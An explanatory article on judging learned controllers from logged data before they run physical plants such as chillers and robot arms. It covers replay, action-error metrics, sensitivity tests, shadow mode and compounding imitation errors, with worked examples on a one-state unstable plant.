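# Offline policy evaluation and open-loop checks before a learned controller runs a physical system

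## Why a controller trained on logs is checked before it takes control

Offline policy evaluation and open-loop checks use recorded data to judge a learned controller before it operates a real machine, such as a robot arm, a car, a power station or a building's cooling plant. Engineers usually have logs of the machine running under an existing controller or a human operator. They train a new controller on those logs and must then decide whether to let it act. Running it on the machine would show how well it works, but a bad controller would do harm during that run, so engineers first learn what they can from the logs.

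### The basic terms, on a building's chiller

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller for two chiller plants, which cool the water that carries heat out of large buildings. One plant is on a university campus, and the other serves a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the controller receives an *observation* of 50 values, such as temperatures, water flow rates and the on/off status of equipment. It responds with an *action*, which consists of 12 settings, including target temperatures and commands to switch equipment on or off. A *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses "policy" as a synonym for "feedback controller", the older engineering term.

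Each five-minute step earns a reward, here the negative of the energy the plant used in that step. The *horizon* H is the number of steps over which performance counts, and the *return* is the total reward over them:

return = r(0) + r(1) + ... + r(H−1)

Over one day, H is 288 and the return is the negative of the day's energy use. Weather and occupancy vary, so engineers want to know the expected return, which is the average over the days the plant might face. A high return is not enough, because a policy that saved energy by letting the building get too warm would be useless. The chiller controller also had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings.

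Before the experiment, a fixed set of hand-written rules ran each plant and produced the historical logs, which cover less than a year. These rules are the *logging controller*, which the research literature calls the behaviour policy. The learned controller that might replace them is the *candidate policy*, or target policy. The rules were deterministic, and many of the recorded actions never changed in the data.

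There are two main ways to get a candidate out of such logs. In imitation learning the logged action serves as the right answer: the training program sees pairs of observation and action and fits a policy that reproduces the action, which is ordinary supervised learning. The result is at best roughly as good as whoever produced the data. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards, and looks for actions that would have earned more than the logged ones, without trying any of them on the plant. DeepThermal, a system that *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes, learned combustion control for thermal power units in this way from one to two years of operating records. The ambition to beat the logs brings its own difficulty. As Schoellig and colleagues point out, the learned policy may run into combinations of state and action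 that the dataset barely represents. (The chiller controller was a mixture: it started from historical logs and then retrained daily on data that included its own operation.)

### Open loop and closed loop

Whether a test is open-loop or closed-loop depends on one thing: does the policy's action change its next input?

In an open-loop check, an engineer feeds the candidate controller logged sensor readings, such as last July's, and its outputs don't affect the plant. If it outputs a lower setpoint for the cooling-tower water temperature than the old rules did, the next row of the log still holds the temperatures that the old rules produced. In a closed-loop trial, the same setpoint goes to the real plant. The towers draw more power, the water gets colder, the chillers run more efficiently, and five minutes later the sensors measure conditions that the candidate helped to produce.

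In shadow mode, a policy runs on live sensor readings while another controller acts. This is still an open-loop check because the policy's actions are not applied to the plant. A simulator closes the loop by applying them to a model of the plant. Control engineers also use "open loop" in a slightly different sense, for a sequence of controls fixed in advance. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such a sequence with a policy, which picks each control from the current state. A policy under an open-loop check is still a feedback rule, but its actions do not affect the states it sees next.

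### Why a good score on held-out data is not enough

For an image classifier, engineers set aside part of the data, measure the error on it, and use that to predict the error in use. This works as long as future images come from the same source as the test images. The classifier's answers do not affect which image arrives next.

A controller's actions affect the situations it faces next. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of learned driving systems, an open-loop test scores a policy on situations the expert reached, while a closed-loop test scores it on situations the policy itself creates. The difference between those two sets of situations is called *distribution shift*. Small errors can also compound, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the horizon,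 even in a stable plant.

A chiller log records the energy used after the action that the old rules took, but not what the plant would have used after a different one. A classifier's test set doesn't have this gap, because it contains the right label for every image and so any answer can be marked. If the candidate controller departs from the logged action, its choice may be worse, just as good or better, but held-out action error counts all three as mistakes.

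Luo and colleagues trained a model to predict energy use from the observation and the action together, and found that its predictions often didn't depend on the action. The logged actions hardly varied, so the model could reach a low prediction error from the observation alone. Such a model is useless for choosing actions, since it predicts the same energy use whatever the controller does. They warn that a model that predicts well for the old rules' actions may not predict well for the new controller's.

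Low error on held-out data does not show that a learned controller will succeed on the physical system. The most direct recent evidence comes from Cowling (2026), who, in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of imitation policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost arm and compared their held-out scores with 930 real attempts. The policy with the lowest held-out action error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In nearly all of its attempts, the arm never left its rest pose. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain that failure because the human demonstrator always moved. The study covers one task on one arm, and part of the mismatch between error and success arises because it scored different policies over different lengths of time.

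### What the first closed-loop trial costs

When held-out error does not show whether a controller will work, testing it on the real plant is risky. A car or a robot arm can injure someone. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) notes that an unreliable cooling policy in a data center can overheat equipment and interrupt critical services. In a factory, a batch made at the wrong temperature is lost. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, add that even uneventful attempts use time, equipment, energy and supervision, and that a failed one may leave a robot in a position from which it cannot continue its original plan.

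Real plants also produce data slowly. The chiller produced one sample every five minutes, or about 300 a day, and each of the two live tests took three months. To make the comparison fair, Luo and colleagues alternated the learned controller and the old rules day by day, discarded the two hours after each handover, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. They measured energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. They could not determine which of their design choices produced the savings, because each variant would have needed its own long run. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the result as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout, which seems right.

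A tester can restart a program from exactly the same state for every test, but can't do this with a physical plant. For example, no one can recreate the same hot afternoon in a full building to try a second controller. *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, reports that real runs never restart from identical states, and that small changes in object placement, lighting or wear can make a task much harder or easier. Two candidate controllers therefore never face quite the same test, and it takes many runs to tell which is better.

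These costs are probably one reason why some fields have so little evidence linking offline scores to real results. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers studying data-center cooling rarely connect prediction accuracy to the energy actually saved.

### Gates and their two errors

Engineers turn a check into a decision with a *gate*, a rule fixed in advance that allows or blocks the next stage of testing depending on the check's result. Fixing the rule in advance matters because someone who has already seen the scores can nearly always find a threshold that a favourite candidate meets.

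*BALLAST* (2026) proposes a gate with numerical thresholds for a system that keeps changing an industrial plant's control configuration to hinder attackers. The system uses a simulated copy of the plant to keep the changes safe. At a new site, it would only observe for the first 14 days while the copy learns how the plant behaves. It could start making changes only after the copy's error had stayed below 0.1 for seven consecutive days. The gate is clear and easy to audit. It is also open-loop, because it measures how well the copy predicts a plant that the system has not yet changed.

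A gate can pass a bad policy or block a good one. In the *BALLAST* proposal, a quiet week might let through a copy that would fail in a storm, and one day of faulty sensor readings would restart the count for a sound one. A stricter threshold lets fewer bad policies through but blocks more good ones. Gao and colleagues describe this trade-off in automatic judges of robot trials. Only a more informative check can reduce both errors at once.

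How far a pass can be trusted also depends on the share of candidates that are good. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate policies are good, and a gate passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. It lets through 18 good policies and 8 bad ones, so almost a third of the policies that reach the plant are bad, even though the gate judges 90% of each group correctly. The trial exposes the bad policies that pass, but nobody runs the good policies that the gate blocks, so those losses tend to go uncounted.

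Most plans string several gates together, from the cheapest and most harmless test to the most realistic. The usual order is:

1. checks on logged data;
2. closed-loop runs in a simulator;
3. tests with real hardware on a bench;
4. shadow mode on the live plant;
5. limited control under supervision;
6. normal operation.

*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centers, describes nearly this sequence as its intended path to production, with supervised control starting on a non-critical part of the plant. Gao and colleagues explain that cheap tests come first to screen the candidates, so that expensive hardware trials can be kept for questions the cheap tests cannot resolve. According to *AI Sandboxes* (2026), an offline benchmark does not test feedback, a simulation adds feedback along with the simulator's own errors, bench hardware adds real timing and faults, and a supervised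 field trial adds real operating conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends showing at every step that the earlier result still holds under greater realism and exposure, and adding physical failures to the simulated tests.

### A one-line plant for worked examples

A real chiller is too complicated to calculate by hand. The worked examples in later sections use a plant with a single state:

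x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x is the deviation from a setpoint, such as how many degrees too warm the water is. The control action is u, and w is a random disturbance with mean 0 and variance 1, with a new value drawn at every step. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a similar system, an idealized data center with three heat sources. Each source's deviation grows by 1% per step and also spreads to its neighbours.

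The factor 1.2 makes the plant unstable. With no control (u = 0) and no noise, a deviation of 10 becomes 12, then 14.4, and after ten steps about 62. Even if x starts at the setpoint, the first disturbance moves it away from zero and the plant amplifies the deviation. After t steps without control, the variance of x is (1.44^t − 1)/0.44, which gives a standard deviation of about 9 after ten steps and 58 after twenty. If the factor were below 1 in magnitude, deviations would shrink without control, and an idle controller would do limited harm.

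The logging controller applies u = −0.35 x. Substituting this gives

x(t+1) = 0.85 x(t) + w(t)

so each deviation shrinks by a factor of 0.85 per step, and a deviation of 10 falls to about 2 after ten steps. The noise keeps creating new deviations, and the variance v settles where v = 0.85² v + 1, at about 3.6. That is a standard deviation of 1.9. In general a linear controller stabilizes this plant when the factor that multiplies x lies between −1 and 1. For plants with several states, the corresponding condition is that every eigenvalue of the closed-loop matrix has size below 1.

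The logs of this plant show calm behavior even though the plant itself is unstable. If the logged action is always exactly −0.35 x, the data determine only the combined factor, 0.85. A model with the true factor of 1.2 fits the data perfectly, but so does a model in which the plant's own factor is 0.85 and the control action has no effect. Luo and colleagues found this same mistake in their energy model. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* warns that, in its data center example, a method that wrongly estimates a source's growth factor as less than 1 may treat that source as stable and cool it less.

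## Inspecting a policy's outputs without letting it act

Engineers can find many faults in a candidate policy by running it on recorded or live inputs and inspecting its outputs. These checks take little effort and put nothing at risk. They are best at catching mistakes in how the policy is connected to the rest of the system, such as a temperature supplied in the wrong units, and policies that ignore a reading they should react to.

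### Replaying logged episodes

The usual first check is a replay. A program feeds the policy the observations from a logged episode, step by step, and plots the policy's actions over the recorded ones. An engineer checks whether the policy's curve has the wrong scale, lags behind the recorded one, stays flat where the recorded one changes, or is inverted.

Some robot software includes tools for inspecting a policy's predictions on recorded data. NVIDIA's *Open Loop Evaluation*, part of the manual for a robot manipulation model called mindmap, explains how to step through a recorded demonstration, such as stacking cubes. A 3D view shows the scene as the camera recorded it, the gripper's recent poses, and the next poses the model predicts. Isaac for Healthcare, a toolkit for medical robots, also computes the share of recorded points that lie within a chosen radius of the predicted path. It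 calls this share the "success rate", although no robot attempts the task during the evaluation. The calculation ignores the order of the points, so a predicted path that runs backward scores as well as the correct one. Adding a long detour to the correct path doesn't lower the score either.

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of a UR5 robot arm, used a replay to find a coordinate fault before the model moved the arm. The researchers gave a pretrained model the recorded camera images and instructions and compared its predicted path with the recorded one. The predicted path had the right shape, but on the episode they plot, it was off by 0.196 m (root mean square), enough for a gripper to miss a small object completely. The model's outputs did not match the arm's coordinate system.

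Replay also helps when engineers convert a trained model into a faster form for a robot's onboard computer, since the conversion can change its outputs. Seeed Studio's *Deploy Full-Weight GR00T N1.7 with TensorRT on JetPack 7.2* runs the converted model on a recorded dataset first and sends no commands to any motor. (GR00T is an open NVIDIA model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions.)

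Replay does not test anything between the policy's output and the machine. In *my current issues with setting up groot*, Raysolo describes a simulated humanoid that stood still for 300 steps while the model sent plausible joint angles. The training data contained joint angles, but the robot's interface took target positions for the hands. Raysolo switched to an interface for joint angles, and the robot still did not move. A replay would probably have looked fine, because it would have compared predicted joint angles with recorded ones.

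### Action error

To compare many policies over many episodes, engineers reduce the gap between the two curves to a number. With N logged steps and d numbers per action, the mean squared error is

MSE = (1 / (N·d)) × sum over all steps t and components j of (predicted a_j(t) − recorded a_j(t))²

The square root of the mean squared error, the RMSE, is in the same units as the action. According to *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), driving models are commonly tested offline with this kind of loss, using a human driver's recorded actions as the reference.

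Many robot policies predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, in one pass. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) therefore measures the error over the first h actions of a chunk, with h from one to eight. The researchers draw 1,000 moments from a robot dataset, rescale the actions to a common range and weight every component and step equally. Equal weighting is simple, but it can hide important mistakes. If each action has seven numbers, an eight-step chunk has 56, and opening the gripper one step too early changes only one of them.

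Errors from different tasks are hard to compare. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026), for example, reports robot hand errors in millimeters and errors on a block-pushing task in pixels. It measures the jerkiness of the commanded motion separately, since a policy can stay close to the recorded actions on average and still shake. Even within one task, an error needs a baseline, such as the error of a policy that holds every setting constant, because that policy scores almost perfectly on a log where the settings hardly change.

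Averaging squared errors over a log can favor a bad policy when there are several good ways to act. Suppose half the drivers in a log steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1). A policy that steers straight ahead (0) hits the obstacle but has a mean squared error (MSE) of only 1. A policy that always steers left avoids the obstacle but has an MSE of 2, because it matches half the drivers exactly and differs from the other half by 2.

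MSE also ignores whether an error makes control weaker or stronger. In the one-line plant, the logging controller applies u = −0.35 x, and x has a variance of about 3.6. Take two candidates, u = −0.15 x and u = −0.55 x. Both differ from the logged action by 0.2 x, so both have an MSE of 0.04 × 3.6, or about 0.14. In control, the stronger candidate gives

x(t+1) = 0.65 x(t) + w(t)

and holds the plant closer to its setpoint than the old controller did. The weaker one gives

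x(t+1) = 1.05 x(t) + w(t)

and the deviations grow without limit.

### Limits, units and timing

A limit check tests every action from the replay against fixed bounds. For one of the chiller plants, Luo and colleagues list a range of 40 to 52°F for each chiller's water temperature setpoint and 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute for the condenser pumps. Some bounds apply to changes over time, such as a rule that a chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Engineers also count how often an output sits exactly at a bound, a condition called saturation. A policy that saturates most of the time may have a scaling fault, or it may be commanding more than the equipment can deliver. The check should use the raw output, because a later step that clips actions to the permitted range would hide the problem.

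Bounds can contradict each other. In the chiller plants, they sometimes left no permitted action, and control then went back to the old rules. The team discovered these conflicts when the controller failed to produce an action. A replay that counts the steps with no permitted action could find some of these conflicts before a live run.

An action can also satisfy every bound and still be a poor choice. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested a learned heating controller in an occupied house for a month, with a fixed layer that blocked any setpoint below 17°C. The occupants complained three times, twice when the setpoint and the measured temperature were both 18°C, the temperature they had said they preferred for that time.

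Replay is especially weak at catching slow drift in a setpoint. The chiller controller mostly evaluates settings close to the previous one. Suppose such a policy always adds 0.5°F to the previous setting. In a replay, the previous setting comes from the log at every step, so a logged 44°F gives 44.5°F each time, and the limit check passes. If the policy were running the chiller, it would add 0.5°F to its own last output and reach the upper bound of 52°F after 16 steps, or 80 minutes.

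Unit checks are tedious but worth the time. Luo and colleagues found sensors that used different units from the limits, along with sensors that jumped, stuck at one value or gave physically impossible readings. They turned the faults from the first building into a checklist, which made the same work at the second building much quicker. To check signs and coordinate frames, an engineer can pick a state where the right action is obvious, work out that action by hand and compare it with the policy's output. A sign error inside the policy appears in the replay as a mirror image of the expected action, but finding an error further along, such as a valve that closes when commanded to 100%, requires testing the valve.

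The equipment may also carry out a correct command differently than intended. In the house, the learned controller planned levels of heating power but could only send the thermostat a temperature setpoint. The controller used a sensor in the return air duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere, so the thermostat often stopped the heating early and energy use fell below the controller's predictions. Network faults could also stop a command from arriving, so Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat to confirm that it changed.

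Timing needs its own check because a slow policy does no harm in a replay, where the next observation arrives only when the program requests it. The chiller controller had to decide within one minute of receiving fresh readings, and it scored up to 100,000 possible actions each time. A timing check runs the policy on the computer that will control the machine and records the delay at every step, including the longest. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey that shares its main title with the UR5 study, asks researchers to report the delay per chunk on named hardware. Hardware and software can change the delay substantially. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, for example, reports cutting the model's delay from 125 to 39.9 milliseconds. A robot hand moving at half a meter per second travels about 6 cm in 125 milliseconds and 2 cm in 39.9 milliseconds. Only a test with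 feedback can show whether the task tolerates the delay.

### Changing one input at a time

A policy can closely match the logged actions and still not respond to a reading that matters. To check for this with a *sensitivity test*, an engineer changes only one value in a logged observation and compares the policy's outputs before and after. For example, a cooling policy should cool more if the water is two degrees warmer. The engineer needs an expected direction for the change, and preferably an expected size, but doesn't need a recorded right answer.

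The test distinguishes the two candidates, which action error could not do. Raising x by 1 lowers the weak candidate's output by 0.15 and the strong one's by 0.55. An engineer who knows that the plant multiplies deviations by 1.2 can work out that the output must fall by more than 0.2 to keep the plant stable. The engineer has to get the factor of 1.2 from physics or an experiment, not from the log.

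*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tests robot policies by changing the written instruction and measuring the mean squared distance between the new action and the original one. A distance near zero means that the instruction has almost no effect on the action. A large distance shows that the action changed, but not that it moved toward the right object.

*Z-sight* (2026) also compares the altered actions with demonstrations. Its humanoid robot policy receives a prediction of what the camera will see next. On 11,676 held-out stretches of recorded motion, the researchers replaced that prediction with features of the present image, and the action error rose by 28.3%. When they supplied features of the true future with some noise added, the error fell on all six tasks. The policy therefore uses the prediction. Because it builds each action from random noise, two runs on identical inputs would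 normally differ, so the researchers kept the noise sample the same in every condition.

The altered input in these tests may describe a state the machine can never be in, in which case the policy's response may not matter much. For example, the water may never get warmer while chiller power, pump flow and outdoor temperature all stay the same.

### The chiller study

Luo and colleagues, a team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, used sensitivity tests as their main check before deploying a model. They had no accurate simulator of the plants, so they had to judge new models from recorded data, much of it collected under the old deterministic rules.

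Their controller has no network that outputs an action directly. Instead, a model takes the 50 sensor values and a possible set of 12 actions, and predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes along with the 24 sensor readings that have limits. Every five minutes the controller:

1. generates up to 100,000 permitted actions;
2. uses the model to predict the energy use and sensor readings for each;
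3. discards those that would probably break a sensor limit;
4. usually picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty.

(Ten copies of the model make each prediction, and the spread between them measures the uncertainty. In 5% of steps the controller tries a promising but uncertain action to gather data.)

The controller's quality depends on how the model's predictions change with the action inputs. Early versions of the model often had good prediction loss even though their predictions barely depended on those inputs. If all 100,000 actions get nearly the same predicted energy use, the choice among them is close to arbitrary.

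The team wrote what they call unit tests, after the small automatic tests that programmers use. The test for the chilled-water setpoint starts from a recorded moment when that setpoint was 42°F. It raises or lowers the setpoint by 0.5°F, keeps all other inputs the same, and records how much the predicted energy use changes. The team compares this with the change engineers expect. Other things being equal, a chiller needs less energy to make warmer water, so predicted energy use should fall at 42.5°F and rise at 41.5°F.

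Suppose the expected change is 1% in each direction. A model that ignores the setpoint predicts no change and is off by one percentage point both times. A model that has learned the effect backward is off by two, although its ordinary prediction loss may be just as low.

The expected values came from engineering knowledge and from comparisons within the historical data. The rules tend to run more chillers when the building needs more cooling, so a simple average would mix the effect of the number of chillers with the effect of the cooling load. To separate them, the team compared moments with similar outdoor conditions and cooling load. At about 200 tons, two chillers used more power than one, but at 800 tons they used less. The right response therefore depends on the state, and a test based on the assumption that fewer chillers always save energy would be wrong at the higher load. If the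 rules never changed a setting, no such comparison is possible, and the expected value has to rest on engineering knowledge alone.

The engineers ended up with a few dozen relationships and too many individual tests to read one by one. They combined them into a single score:

score = average over relationships of [ average over data points of |predicted change − expected change| / normalizer ]

The normalizer puts quantities such as energy and water temperature on a common scale. A lower score is better, and this score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

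To improve the score, the team gave the model only 50 of the 176 available sensor readings and split the network into parts, each of which saw only the inputs relevant to its own predictions. They accepted that this sometimes made the ordinary prediction error worse. The model still did not learn some effects, such as how the number of condenser water pumps affects energy use, even though the pumps draw a lot of power. The tests could reveal such gaps, but the old logs lacked the data to fill them. The team therefore trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation and dropped the data from the rules, of which there was about ten times as much.

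Trane had tuned the rules before the two three-month live tests, so the savings of about 9% and 13% might have been larger compared with a typical plant. The controller did better in cool weather and at low load, and stayed within the sensor limits about as often as the rules did.

These results support the system as a whole but do not show how much the unit tests contributed, because nobody ran a model that had failed them alongside one that had passed. Such a comparison, called an ablation, would have needed another long run on plants that kept changing. Heat exchangers clog and work better again after cleaning, temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrates them, and the team several times changed the software that carries out the commands during the experiment. The tests probably helped, because a model whose predictions do not depend on the actions cannot be used to choose between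 them.

The study dates from 2022. The closest later example is *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Zhan and colleagues also worked without a simulator, and used offline policy evaluation and open-loop inspection to choose which models would control the cooling of a commercial data center. Over more than 2,000 hours, the chosen policies improved cooling efficiency by 14 to 21% with no temperature violations. To run comparisons that a production site would not allow, the team built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Two rival learning methods used less energy there but let the air get too warm. The test room allowed ablations of the learning method but not of the inspections, so it is still unclear how many bad policies the inspections kept out.

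Cases like these are rare. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier survey which found that only 11% of studies on reinforcement learning for buildings had reached a real building.

### Past incidents and expert review

Rare events may barely affect average scores, so engineers also replay the logs of past failures. They feed the policy the data recorded in the minutes before a pump trip or a near-collision and look at when its output changes and in which direction. This can expose a policy that reacts late or keeps running the equipment hard based on a stuck sensor's readings. It cannot show that the policy would have prevented the incident, because once the policy chooses a different action from the one logged, the rest of the log describes events that might not have happened. *Sure about that?*, a thread on a Tesla owners' forum, quotes an early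 press report on Tesla's shadow mode. According to the report, Tesla could check after a crash whether its automated system would have avoided it. A replay can show whether and when the system would have braked, but determining whether the car would have stopped in time requires a model of the car and the road.

In expert review, people who know the plant read the policy's proposed actions and object to the strange ones. Luo and colleagues regularly compared their learned controller's decisions with those of the rule-based controller. Several times, the rule-based controller had taken an action that the learned controller would also have chosen if one of its limits had not ruled it out. The team and Trane then relaxed the limit.

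Reviewers who treat the rules as correct can also reject good actions. The controller sometimes set a chiller to 47°F, although one limit required the supply water to stay at or below 45°F. This setting met the limit because the chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, which measured the water at 45°F. The controller also chose colder condenser water than the rules did, which made the cooling towers work harder but reduced the plant's total power use.

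A neural network is hard to review directly, so *LC-Opt* trains a decision tree to imitate it. The tree for the cooling towers matches the network's actions to within about 0.12°C on average. Its first splits use the outdoor wet-bulb temperature (which sets how far evaporation can cool the water) and the supply water temperature, as an engineer would hope. But the tree has 1,695 nodes, too many for anyone to read in full. The tree for the server cooling valves is less accurate and accounts for only about 74% of the variation in the network's actions, so a reviewer who approves it is approving a different policy from the one that will run.

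### Shadow mode

Shadow mode moves the comparison from logged to live data while the existing controller keeps running the system. *LC-Opt* describes a planned version for data center cooling, in which software logs the candidate's actions and compares them with those of the existing system. Live data include problems that a cleaned log leaves out, such as late or missing readings, a recently recalibrated sensor, or weather absent from the training data. Shadow mode therefore tests the software and the timing better than replay does.

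The term "shadow mode" has other uses. 42how, an automotive news site, reports that its definition in the car industry is unclear. In the usual account, the system makes driving decisions without controlling the car, and a disagreement with the human driver triggers a data upload. These uploads are a good source of difficult cases, but measuring how often the system agrees with drivers also requires counting the hours without disagreements. *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024) uses "shadow mode" for a training scheme in which the learned policy takes control in more and more states. In those states, the policy runs in closed loop, with the risks that brings.

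In ordinary shadow mode the inputs are live, but another controller still produces the states behind them. On the one-line plant, the state follows

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − 0.35 x(t) + w(t)

whatever the candidate proposes, because its output appears nowhere in the equation. Consider again the weak candidate, u = −0.15 x. The old controller keeps x within a few units of the setpoint, so the candidate proposes mild corrections that differ from the real ones by about 0.38 (RMSE). A year of shadow mode would measure that difference very precisely. It would never show the growing deviations that begin once the candidate takes over.

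## How feedback turns small action errors into failure

When a policy controls a physical system, an action error causes a deviation that may die out or grow, depending on the system and the direction of the error.

### Two candidates with the same error

The two candidates for the one-line plant show both outcomes. Candidate A applies u = −0.55 x and candidate B applies u = −0.15 x. Both have an MSE of 0.144 on the log.

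In a noise-free example that starts at x = 10, the logging controller applies −3.5 and B proposes −1.5, so B's error is 2. In a replay, the logged action takes effect and x falls to 8.5, where B's error is 1.7. After ten steps x is about 2 and the error is 0.4. In closed loop, B's own action takes effect and x rises to 10.5, where the error is 2.1. After ten steps x is 16.3, and after 50 it is 115. Candidate A, also in closed loop, multiplies x by 0.65 at every step and brings it down to 0.13 in ten steps.

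The results in the table below include the noise again, and every policy starts from states typical of the log. The table also includes a third candidate, C, which reacts far more strongly than the old controller.

| Policy | MSE on the log | Factor on x per step | Standard deviation of x after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging controller, u = −0.35 x | 0 | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| A, u = −0.55 x | 0.144 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
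| B, u = −0.15 x | 0.144 | 1.05 | 42 |
| C, u = −2.1 x | 11.0 | −0.9 | 2.3 |

C's MSE is 77 times B's, yet C keeps the plant near its setpoint. C overshoots at every step, but without new disturbances each overshoot is smaller than the last. The loop is stable when the control gain (the number that multiplies −x) lies between 0.2 and 2.2. The direction of an error matters more here than its size because the logging controller's gain of 0.35 is close to the lower limit. A policy can exceed that gain by up to 1.85 and remain stable, but can fall short of it by only 0.15.

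B's error on the log also understates how large its errors will become when it runs the plant. Its typical error on the log is only 0.38, but after B has run the plant for 50 steps, its actions typically differ by 8.4 from what the old controller would have done in the same states.

### How mistakes add up over a long task

In the theory of imitation learning, the logging controller is the "expert". Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imperfect imitation can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose that the action is a choice among options, such as how many chillers to run, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the policy's error rate on the expert's states, meaning the share of steps at which it picks a different option. Over T steps,

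cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T² ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake. Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the expert, so the error rate from the log applies, and the probability of a mistake somewhere in the episode is at most Tε. The other factor comes from the number of steps a mistake can affect. After the mistake, the policy may be in a state that the log doesn't cover, where its error rate could be anything. In the worst case, it incurs the maximum cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

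A day of chiller control has T = 288 steps. A policy that makes one mistake per 1,000 logged steps (ε = 0.001) makes about 0.29 mistakes per day in a replay. If the mistakes are equally likely at every step, the worst case in closed loop is about 42 bad steps per day. If they all fall on the first step, the policy has a 29% chance of making all 288 steps bad, for an average of 83 bad steps per day, or T²ε. Doubling the horizon quadruples that bound.

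The bound describes a worst case, although Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to problems that reach it. They also show when the growth is only linear. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + u T ε

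The proof starts with an episode that the expert controls throughout, then replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u to the loss, and only if the policy errs at that step. If the expert can always recover within five steps, u is about 5 and the chiller policy loses at most 1.4 steps per day.

But in this second bound, ε is instead the error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches, and that rate cannot be measured from the old log. In the one-line plant, the old controller could recover from any deviation that B causes, since it multiplies x by 0.85 at each step. B still fails because it remains in control and its errors grow with x.

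### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to collect data on those missing states. It works as follows:

1. train a policy on the expert's demonstrations;
2. run that policy and record the states it reaches;
3. ask the expert for the right action in each of those states;
4. add the new pairs of state and action to the dataset, and train again on everything;
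5. repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best in validation.

Suppose the first round produces B, which drives x to 20. The expert would apply −7 there, but B applies −3, so this one example has a squared error of 16, more than 100 times B's average on the original log. A few such examples are enough to move the next policy's gain toward the expert's 0.35.

After enough rounds (roughly proportional to u × T), at least one of the policies achieves the linear bound, apart from a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected over the rounds. If no policy of the chosen type can imitate the expert well on those states, more rounds don't help. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

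On a physical system, step 2 is already a closed-loop trial of an unfinished policy. Ross and colleagues let the expert choose some of the actions in early rounds, which reduces the number of bad states but doesn't rule them out. The expert must also judge situations that the policy created. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) notes that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a half-trained policy would reach.

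### Continuous actions

Counting mistakes does not work for a continuous action such as a valve position, because a learned policy almost never outputs exactly the expert's number. Candidates A and B differ from the logged action whenever x is not zero, so ε is 1 for both and the bound permits any outcome. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that a learner given n noise-free examples can reduce its typical error to about 1/n and still miss the exact value every time.

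For discrete actions, the paper describes later theory that improves on the quadratic bound. If training minimizes the log-loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action), a longer horizon may do no harm. The theory compares whole episodes instead of adding up errors at separate steps. If the policy departs from the expert in only 5% of episodes, its average loss is at most 5% of the largest possible loss in an episode, however long the episode is. A deterministic policy with continuous actions departs from the expert in nearly every episode, so the result does not carry over. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors can grow exponentially.

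The paper's main result concerns plants that settle without any control and experts that also keep them stable. Even then, there are problems where a learner can get a small error on the expert's data but an error about 1.05^H times larger in operation, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. That factor is 11.5 over 50 steps and more than a million over 288. The result covers every method that learns from logs alone, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the resulting policy is smooth, reacts only to the current state and adds at most a fixed kind of random noise.

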